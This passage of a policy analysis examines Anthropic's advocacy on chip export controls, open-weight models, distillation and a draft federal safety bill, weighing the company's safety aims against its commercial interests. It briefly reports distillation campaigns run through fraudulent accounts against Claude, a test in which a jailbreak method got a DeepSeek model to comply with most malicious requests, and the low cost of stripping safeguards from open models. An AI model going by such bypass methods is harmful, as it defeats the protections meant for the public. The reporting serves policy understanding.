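The largest figure is a forecast that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, so it doesn't measure the gap under existing ones. According to another analysis, based on Nvidia's and Huawei's plans for future chips, Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That calculation depends on both companies meeting their plans, leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and counts all of Nvidia's output, wherever it is sold.

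Huawei's share can also fall while its output grows rapidly. If Huawei increased its output by half in a year while Nvidia tripled its own, Huawei's share would drop from 4% to 2%. This helps reconcile Anthropic's view that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind with James's report that they are taking over their home market. Huawei can win most of the customers in China and still make too few chips for China's developers to catch up.

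Smuggling and overseas rental add to the Chinese supply. Estimates of smuggling come mainly from court cases and journalists' investigations, so they miss smuggling that went undetected. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, alleging that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales there in the quarter to October 2026. ARI (2025), a letter to senators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the think tank American Compass, cites reports that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months after the US tightened the controls.

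The law firm Steptoe lists other ways around the rules, such as buying through subsidiaries and third countries, and stockpiling chips before new controls begin. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or major source of China's supply.

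Anthropic's evidence on chip rental is a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody has published a reliable total for such rentals. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire, drawing on *The New York Times*, writes that Megaspeed had no customers and very little money when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, and that Alibaba then committed to being its main customer.

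Smuggling and rental show that Chinese developers can get around the controls and that they want more chips than they can get legally. People would not risk prison to smuggle in chips that were plentiful at home.

Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who blame export controls for their shortage of compute, and one who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Chhabra told senators that President Xi Jinping had conceded in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies". Anthropic discounts Chinese officials who call the controls futile, because they may be trying to influence American policy. But executives who complain of a shortage also have motives, since they want to buy more chips and can use a shortage to excuse a model that trails its American competitors.

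Beijing restricted imports of the H200s that Washington allowed, probably to keep customers for domestic chipmakers. This complicates the claim that compute was the only thing holding China back, because the government would then have had good reason to let its companies import every chip they could. Part of the shortage in 2026 was therefore China's own choice, though the American controls had given it a reason to want independence.

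The gap between what American and Chinese models can do is easier to measure. Anthropic says only that American models are "at least several months ahead". The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Tests may understate the gap if Chinese developers train their models to do well on them, or if American developers keep their best models private.

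A rough calculation shows how this compares with the gap in chips. If capability depended only on training compute, and the leader's compute grew at a steady rate, then:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the leader's compute grows fourfold every year (an assumed round figure), an 11-fold disadvantage gives a lag of ln 11 / ln 4 years, or about 21 months, which is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A seven-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of about 2.2 times. So either Chinese developers have much more compute for their largest training runs than national totals suggest, or they make up for most of the shortage in other ways. Concentrating chips on a few projects, better training methods and distillation could all contribute.

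The seven-month gap also doesn't show what the controls achieved. They began in October 2022, so Epoch's series includes no period without them. American developers also have more money, and Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to compete. A company that can't afford 100,000 chips would lag whether or not it could legally buy them. The controls probably slow Chinese developers, since their executives, smugglers and customers abroad all behave as though chips are scarce, but nobody has shown how much of the gap the controls account for.

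### How much of the benefit goes to Anthropic

If the controls work, they affect others besides American developers. Nvidia loses sales. Chinese chipmakers gain a home market with less foreign competition, and data centres in Southeast Asia lose Chinese tenants. Businesses anywhere that use cheap Chinese models lose if those models improve more slowly.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also gain from weaker Chinese rivals, but Anthropic still has a commercial incentive to lobby for export controls. Suppose the controls moved $10 billion a year of business spending from Chinese to American developers, and Anthropic won 30% of it. At 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar, Anthropic would earn another $1.2 billion a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbying. But its American rivals would receive the other 70% of the spending even if they did no lobbying. On commercial grounds alone, each developer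 would prefer that another did the lobbying and took the blame from Nvidia and the White House.

Anthropic may gain more from the controls than other US developers. Its customers who pay by use can switch quickly to a cheaper model, and unlike Google, it has no advertising business to fall back on. But its customers pay high prices because they want the most capable model available, and a Chinese model seven months behind doesn't offer that, so the controls might help a developer of mid-priced models more.

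The controls also have a limited effect on existing competition. Once a Chinese developer has released an open-weight model, an American business can run it on chips in the United States, where no export control applies, so the controls can't make that model more expensive or unavailable. They help Anthropic by delaying the next model and by leaving Chinese companies fewer chips to serve customers themselves.

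Anthropic could also benefit as a buyer of compute, because other customers can buy the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. But legal sales to China are small. At $2.4 billion a quarter, H200 sales would total $9.6 billion a year, about 1% of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, and those chips are a generation old. Shutting Chinese tenants out of foreign data centres could free up more capacity, but there is no good estimate of how much.

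In the longer term, the controls might hurt Anthropic. The CSIS essay warns that they push China to design products without American technology, which American rules then cannot restrict. If Chinese chipmakers succeed, Chinese developers will have a secure and perhaps cheaper supply of chips. A company planning for the 2040s would worry about this more than one that expects the decisive events to happen by 2028. Anthropic's support for the controls is therefore consistent with its stated beliefs about timing, but also with wanting to protect its sales over the next few years.

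### The GAIN AI Act

Anthropic's interest was most direct in the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill from autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft backed the bill. Nvidia opposed it, and Meta and Google did not comment.

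The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to announce planned sales of advanced chips to China or about two dozen other countries of concern, and to give American buyers the right to buy those chips instead. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause one in the next 12 months.

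Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 chips, American buyers want 95 and Chinese buyers want 20. Without the bill, the chipmaker decides who goes without, and a Chinese buyer who offers more can get chips ahead of an American. With the bill, American buyers get their 95 and Chinese buyers get at most 5. If the chipmaker could produce 120, it could supply everyone, and the bill would change little apart from the paperwork.

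ARI argued in the bill's favour that if chips weren't scarce, as Nvidia said, the company could easily supply American buyers first and then sell to China. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out". ARI also argued that shortages hurt startups and universities most, because chipmakers serve their largest customers first, and that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for Americans. The bill put no limits on sales to allies.

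Opponents replied that there was no shortage, or that something other than chips was in short supply. The CSIS essay quotes a White House official, Michael Kratsios, saying in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings cites Amazon's chief executive and Microsoft's finance chief, who both told investors in October 2025 that the main constraint was electric power or space. If they were right, the two companies, which both backed the bill, could expect little immediate benefit from it, though Amazon's chief executive added that the bottleneck might move to chips.

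Brookings also objected that a buyer in China would offer less for chips that an American buyer could claim at the last moment, and that foreign chipmakers could use the public notices to undercut their American competitors. It thought the bill defined a backlog so vaguely that officials could dispute honest forecasts. Brookings receives donations from Amazon and Microsoft, so its criticism went against the apparent interests of two donors. The CSIS essay called the bill protectionism because it would have covered even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

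That last objection bears on Anthropic's motive. The bill allowed sales to China once Americans had enough chips, which would suit someone who wanted cheaper chips, while someone who worried only about China would prefer an outright ban. But Anthropic had also opposed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and the administration had just reopened those sales. Supporting the bill may have been the best available way to limit them.

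Congress left the bill out of the defence act in December 2025, but the H200 rule of January 2026 adopted much of its substance by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. If Anthropic had mainly wanted priority over Chinese buyers, the rule would have given it most of what it wanted and little reason to attack the sales. Amodei attacked them anyway, which suggests that keeping compute from China mattered more to Anthropic than getting chips for itself. His criticism can't show whether Anthropic wanted this for security or to hold back Chinese competitors.

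### Nvidia as opponent, supplier and investor

Nvidia was wrong in 2025 to dismiss Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales". PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced them to real cases. In 2022 a woman was caught with 200 processors in a false pregnancy belly, and in 2023 two men were found taking graphics chips into China with live lobsters. But these were poor examples of the problem, since ordinary processors can't train frontier models and both cases involved far fewer chips than a frontier developer needs. The charges over Supermicro's servers are much better evidence for Anthropic's argument.

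Nvidia has since changed its position on chip smuggling. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee quotes Huang's earlier claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 Huang told the same committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

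In a written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He described new technology for detecting smuggled chips and said no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire found Huang's answers to senators evasive because he would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. That number would help show how much compute Chinese developers have.

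Huang's admission supports what Anthropic said about smuggling, but Anthropic could still profit from stopping it. Huang also said that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first", which is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act that Nvidia had fought a year earlier. The remaining disagreement is about whether the law should enforce that priority and how much Nvidia should then be allowed to sell to China.

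Anthropic has reasons not to offend Nvidia. It runs some of its models on Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, six months after the "tall tales" dispute, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's systems. Amodei made the comparison with nuclear weapons two months later. The remark carried some risk, because Nvidia, whose chips are in short supply, could favour other customers or decline to invest more.

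The risk was limited, however, because Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, and both companies are increasing production. Anthropic can therefore criticise Nvidia more freely than a developer with only one supplier could. Google and Amazon are also large investors in Anthropic, and they compete with Nvidia in chips, so they lose less than Nvidia does when Washington restricts Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic despite their earlier quarrel, so Anthropic had good reason to expect that speaking out again would not end the relationship.

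## Effects on developers of open-weight models

Anthropic's proposals for mandatory testing and limits on distillation affect open-weight models more directly than export controls do. Testing could stop a developer from publishing its weights, and limits on distillation would deprive Chinese laboratories of some of their training data.

### How free models compete with Claude

A business that switches from Claude to an open-weight model stops paying Anthropic for each request. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. The business can also train the model further on its own records, and nobody can withdraw its copy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that most leading American models are available only through subscriptions or paid online access.

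An open model can take business from Claude even if it is less capable. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, recommends keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a company sends a closed model a million requests a month at 5 cents each, and an open model could handle 80% of them for 1 cent each. Moving those requests would cut the company's monthly bill from $50,000 to $18,000, and the closed developer would lose 80% of its revenue from that customer.

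*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Chinese laboratories charge far less than foreign competitors for high-end products. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites a finding that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Neither number measures how much business Claude has lost, because many derivatives may be abandoned experiments and the 80% figure excludes developers who use only closed models.

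The Republican chairmen of two House committees published better evidence on particular companies on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. The chairmen's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

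If Airbnb paid a closed model's developer 5 cents per interaction (an invented price), its assistant would bring that developer about $1.5 million a year, a trivial sum for Anthropic. Programming matters much more to Anthropic, because Claude Code produced much of its growth in 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists coding projects, customer assistance and inventory among the three companies' uses of Chinese models.

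There is also evidence that the threat is limited. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models, and that Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their best models private. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that businesses were still paying Anthropic premium prices in July. Businesses that use open-weight models also remain partly dependent on the vendor, because they can keep the version they have but may have to pay for the next one or do without it. The House chairmen write that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

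### Which duties an open developer can meet

The three state laws that Anthropic backed mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do whether or not they release their weights. Illinois also requires an annual audit, which is no harder for developers that release their weights. The June 2026 framework is more demanding. Its duties for developers don't refer to open weights, but some are written as if a developer still controls its model after release.

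| Duty | Position of a developer that publishes its weights |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, model documentation and risk reports | Can comply, with less knowledge of how people use the model |
| Incident reports | Can report only what it finds out |
| Independent evaluation | Can comply, but may find it harder to get a favourable result |
| Security for weights | Can comply before release; afterwards there is little left to protect |
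| Monitoring for distillation | Can monitor only its own online service |
| Restricting access to a released model | Cannot recall downloaded copies |

The publication duties affect open and closed models almost equally, since a developer can describe its tests and its reasoning about risk as easily for one as for the other. But people who run a downloaded model don't share their conversations with its developer, so the developer will hear about fewer incidents. The definition of an incident in Anthropic's framework also fits open models badly. It includes the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights, which means a break-in if the model is closed but could include any user's removal of the safeguards, in breach of the licence, if it is open. The House chairmen say that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing.

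Independent evaluation creates the largest difference between open and closed developers. An outside evaluator can examine either kind of model, and the government could block further releases if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help on 200 of 1,000 test requests and the evaluator will accept no more than 10. A closed developer can add filters that catch 98% of the dangerous answers, leaving four, so the model passes. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters, so the evaluator has to count all 200. The open developer would have to make the model itself less dangerous, for example by leaving certain data out of its training.

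Under the framework, an agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and in this example the agency does. The open model fails because it is easier to misuse, and a regulator with no interest in Anthropic's sales would have the same reason to fail it. The rule would still favour companies that sell closed models. It would matter most for the most capable open models, which also compete most closely with Claude.

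Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't restrict access to copies that other people hold. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the American frontier, on 27 July 2026. Earlier that summer, US export controls had forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The government couldn't have done the same to Kimi K3 after that release. Moonshot could have closed its online service and asked hosting companies to delete their copies, but private copies would have remained. Because regulators can't reverse such a release, they have good reason to be stricter beforehand.

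Security may cost an open-weight developer less, because it has to protect the weights only until it publishes them. But the framework requires stronger security for models whose theft could cause more harm. A regulator might reasonably ask why a company that must protect a dangerous model from theft is allowed to publish its weights later.

The framework also asks developers to watch for unauthorised distillation, and would create channels for reporting it to the government and to other large developers. A developer can see suspicious requests on its own service, but not when other people run its model on their own computers. If its licence permits distillation, however, its users are authorised to distil the model, so the duty adds almost no burden.

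### Small developers, Meta and the Chinese laboratories

Small open developers would have none of these duties, because they fall below the framework's thresholds. But many of them build on weights released by a much larger company, and an exemption doesn't help them if that company stops releasing weights. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that when officials were said to be considering a ban on Chinese models, Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban on open models an "existential threat to hundreds of companies". A testing rule would hurt such companies less than a ban, since they could keep using older models and any new ones that passed.

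The framework would probably cover Meta, which could easily afford the documents and evaluations but might lose the freedom to publish its best model. If a Meta model passed only with filters in place, Meta could sell access to it, as Anthropic does with its models, and publish a weaker one.

Testing requirements could affect the large Chinese laboratories least, because American regulators would struggle to enforce them in China. The framework also puts no duties on American businesses that host or use Chinese models. A testing law might therefore stop Meta from releasing a model while Alibaba released an equally dangerous one that American companies could download.

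That outcome would harm American open-weight developers without removing Anthropic's lowest-priced competitors. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that estimated chip smuggling, argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers, and the House chairmen found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses want. Export controls and limits on distillation would do more to protect Claude's prices because they would slow the Chinese laboratories.

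### Distillation and how much it explains

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many prompts, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a published example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a Qwen model. A laboratory short of chips can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

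Developers commonly use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories went through resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

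Some of the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which a laboratory can use to teach its own model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and could then reward its own model for those Claude graded highly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

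Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, but OpenAI, Google and xAI have reported similar attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported.

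In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official quoted by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington has used the dispute to prepare export controls and sanctions aimed at models themselves, and to extend its domestic policy into diplomacy.

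People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House China committee in April 2026, wanted to stop the distillation campaigns but said distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

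The question is hard to answer from the number of requests. If each of the 16.5 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total 33 billion tokens. Training a model on 20 trillion tokens would involve about 600 times as much text from other sources. But laboratories use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of very good data can make a large difference. To measure the effect, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data.

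The uncertainty also affects Anthropic's case for export controls. Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because much of that progress comes from American models. This may well be right, but if a Chinese lag counts as evidence that the controls work, and Chinese success counts as evidence of distillation or smuggling, no result would count against the controls. Anthropic would need an independent estimate of how much distillation contributes to avoid this problem.

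### What limits on distillation would protect

Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American laboratories to be able to share information about them with each other and the government. It argues on safety grounds that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that Chinese security services can use it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* supports the second point with a review of dozens of Chinese papers. It reports that military and public-security systems already use models built partly by distillation.

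Anthropic cites a test by CAISI, the federal evaluation body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is strong evidence that the DeepSeek model was poorly protected, but it doesn't show that distillation was the cause. A laboratory could add or neglect safeguards whether it distils Claude or trains a model entirely on its own data.

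Revenue is also at stake. Anthropic says the three laboratories targeted "Claude's most differentiated capabilities", including reasoning, tool use and coding. Businesses pay Anthropic for those abilities, and a competitor that copies them cheaply can undercut it. Coding ability also affects safety, since a model that writes software well is likely to be better at finding and exploiting flaws in it. Limits on distillation would therefore protect both safety and revenue, and the evidence so far doesn't show which matters more to Anthropic.

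The scope of any future law against training on Claude's answers would help show whether Anthropic's advocacy serves its commercial interests. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's answers without permission. If an American startup used those answers to build a cheap bookkeeping model that competed with Claude, it could break the terms without endangering anyone. A law that made this illegal would mainly protect Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's public proposals don't go that far, since they concern Chinese laboratories and fraudulent accounts.

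Critics also call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios notes. The settlement weakens any claim that Anthropic has always respected others' intellectual property, but it has no bearing on whether a distilled model is dangerous.

### Amodei's position and the charge that he wants a ban

The dispute over open weights intensified after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reports spread that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many others published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google also signed, though both sell closed models. Amazon signed too, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor. Anthropic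 was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

Critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its closed-model business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some supporters of open models also blamed the company for the Trump administration's tougher attitude, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

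Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which he considers equally dangerous whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, and thinks open weights may make this easier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning legitimate American businesses from using open-weights models would stop neither danger. He asked instead for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

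Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models is useful evidence about motive. The ban would have removed many of Claude's cheapest competitors at no cost to Anthropic, and Amodei wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition. A company interested only in its sales would have had reason to support the ban or stay silent. But the evidence is weaker because he spoke after most of the industry had condemned the idea. He also continued to ask for measures that would weaken future Chinese models.

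The letter's signatories make a serious safety argument against relying on closed models. They say that outsiders can't easily detect when a closed model fails, and that a few large providers would become single points of failure. They add that with open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards, and defenders can use models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, but he disputed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute even in the best case. He didn't address the concern about single points of failure in his post.

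Events in cybersecurity give each side some support. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An open release can't give defenders this kind of head start because attackers get the model on the same day. But Anthropic also decided who got the head start, and the signatories object to that concentration of power. The head start was also short. About five months later, according to the House chairmen, an American developer found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level.

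*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by lawyers at Mishcon de Reya, takes a position between the two. It accepts that the fears about cyberattacks are credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends rules based on capability and risk, with openness as only one consideration. Amodei says he wants something close to this, so much of the disagreement is about how the tests would work.

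Kahn reports that Sacks made a broader version of the charge in August 2026, writing that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute". Anthropic's published proposals don't support this claim for all open models. They don't ban open weights, and they exempt developers below the thresholds. But they would let a government block an open model but allow a closed developer to sell the same model with filters. If most open models near the frontier failed the tests, the proposals would come close to banning the ones that compete most directly with Claude.

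Amodei says that the risk of open models should be judged by testing, and that better methods might make them safer. He mentions research on training methods that Anthropic did with the company AE Studio. If such methods work, a developer could publish a very capable model that still passes the tests, and Anthropic would have helped its open-weight competitors stay in the market.

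## What Anthropic's draft bill and lobbying records show

Anthropic's public proposals do not specify who would test a model, how dangerous it would have to be before the government could act, or who would make the final decision. The company answered these questions in a confidential draft bill shared with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

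Safety advocates attacked this private draft as too weak and said it would protect Anthropic from regulators. If Sacks were right that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only it can easily comply, the draft should have been strict.

### The draft and the FRONTIER Act

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan lists three other sponsors, two of them Republicans. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the act the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI.

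The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and sorts them by size. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A "very large" one has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Anthropic easily meets the higher revenue threshold and almost certainly meets the higher spending threshold.

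| Issue | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified third parties | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence from the Commerce Department, which can revoke it |
| Payment | Mentions public money and a common industry fund | Developers may pay, whatever the result | Developers hire them, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes |
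| Blocking a model | Possible government power, perhaps through a court | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Commerce can issue an order itself, and courts review it later |
| Harm threshold | Significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same numbers, but more kinds of danger count |
| Later rules | Yearly review of which companies are covered | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements and updates them |
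| State laws | Override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and bars states from suspending models | Overrides laws on the same three subjects |

### Who checks the models and who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants to evaluate very large developers must first give the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must then report on each developer at least every six months. Commerce must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator shows that it reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

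This gives evaluators a commercial reason to be strict, because an evaluator that misses a serious danger could lose its whole business. The Act weakens that incentive somewhat by protecting licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators in Anthropic's draft can certify themselves and need not meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

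Both bills let developers pay the people who check them. The draft bars payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for the yearly compliance audits it requires of all large developers. This prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire someone more lenient the next year. The common fund Anthropic mentioned in June would have helped with this, as long as developers didn't also choose their own evaluators.

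Bullock's criticism also undermines one argument that the draft is meant to exclude competitors. The Chinese journalist 陈 (2026) argues in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* that established companies could adapt to the draft most cheaply, while newcomers would face an absurdly high cost to enter the market. But if evaluators compete to be cheap and undemanding, evaluation can't be a large part of that cost. The draft's security requirements would cost more and could still burden newcomers.

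### How the government could stop a release

The October draft contains the blocking power that Anthropic had asked for in June, but makes it hard to use.

Under the draft, an evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To act on the report, the department must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. According to Hashim, the judge must also weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

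Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays in use. He also thought the draft would probably make an order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets an order take effect before a hearing. Its evaluators have the same 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip that step if the danger is too close. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the department has to prove its case. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and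 the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A judge can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years.

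If the government blocked a model that produces half of Anthropic's sales (an invented share) for 45 days, the company would lose about $5 billion in revenue at the October run rate of $81 billion, assuming none of those customers moved to its other models. Under Anthropic's draft, it would normally keep selling the model while the judge considered the case. The limits on the blocking power are therefore worth far more to Anthropic than any saving on audits, which cost perhaps a million dollars a year.

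### The harm threshold

The draft's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, comes from California's SB 53, which uses those numbers mainly to define the risks that a developer must assess and report. The draft also uses them to limit when the government can stop a model, and it requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. Even if the threshold is reasonable for deciding which risks a company must report, it may be too high for deciding when the government can intervene.

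陈 observes that none of the AI accidents disclosed so far would have reached the threshold. This is true of the damage they did, but the draft concerns the harm a model might do, so a model that had hurt nobody could still qualify if the department proved that a catastrophe was imminent.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and allows emergency orders only for a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so on this point the two bills are closer than the criticism suggests. They differ mainly in which dangers they cover. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

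The draft bill does not include automated AI research, the fourth danger in Anthropic's June framework, among its grounds for blocking a model. Hashim credits the draft with handling the risks of such research in other ways. He also thinks its rules on company security and models escaping containment improve on the FRONTIER Act.

### Later rules and state laws

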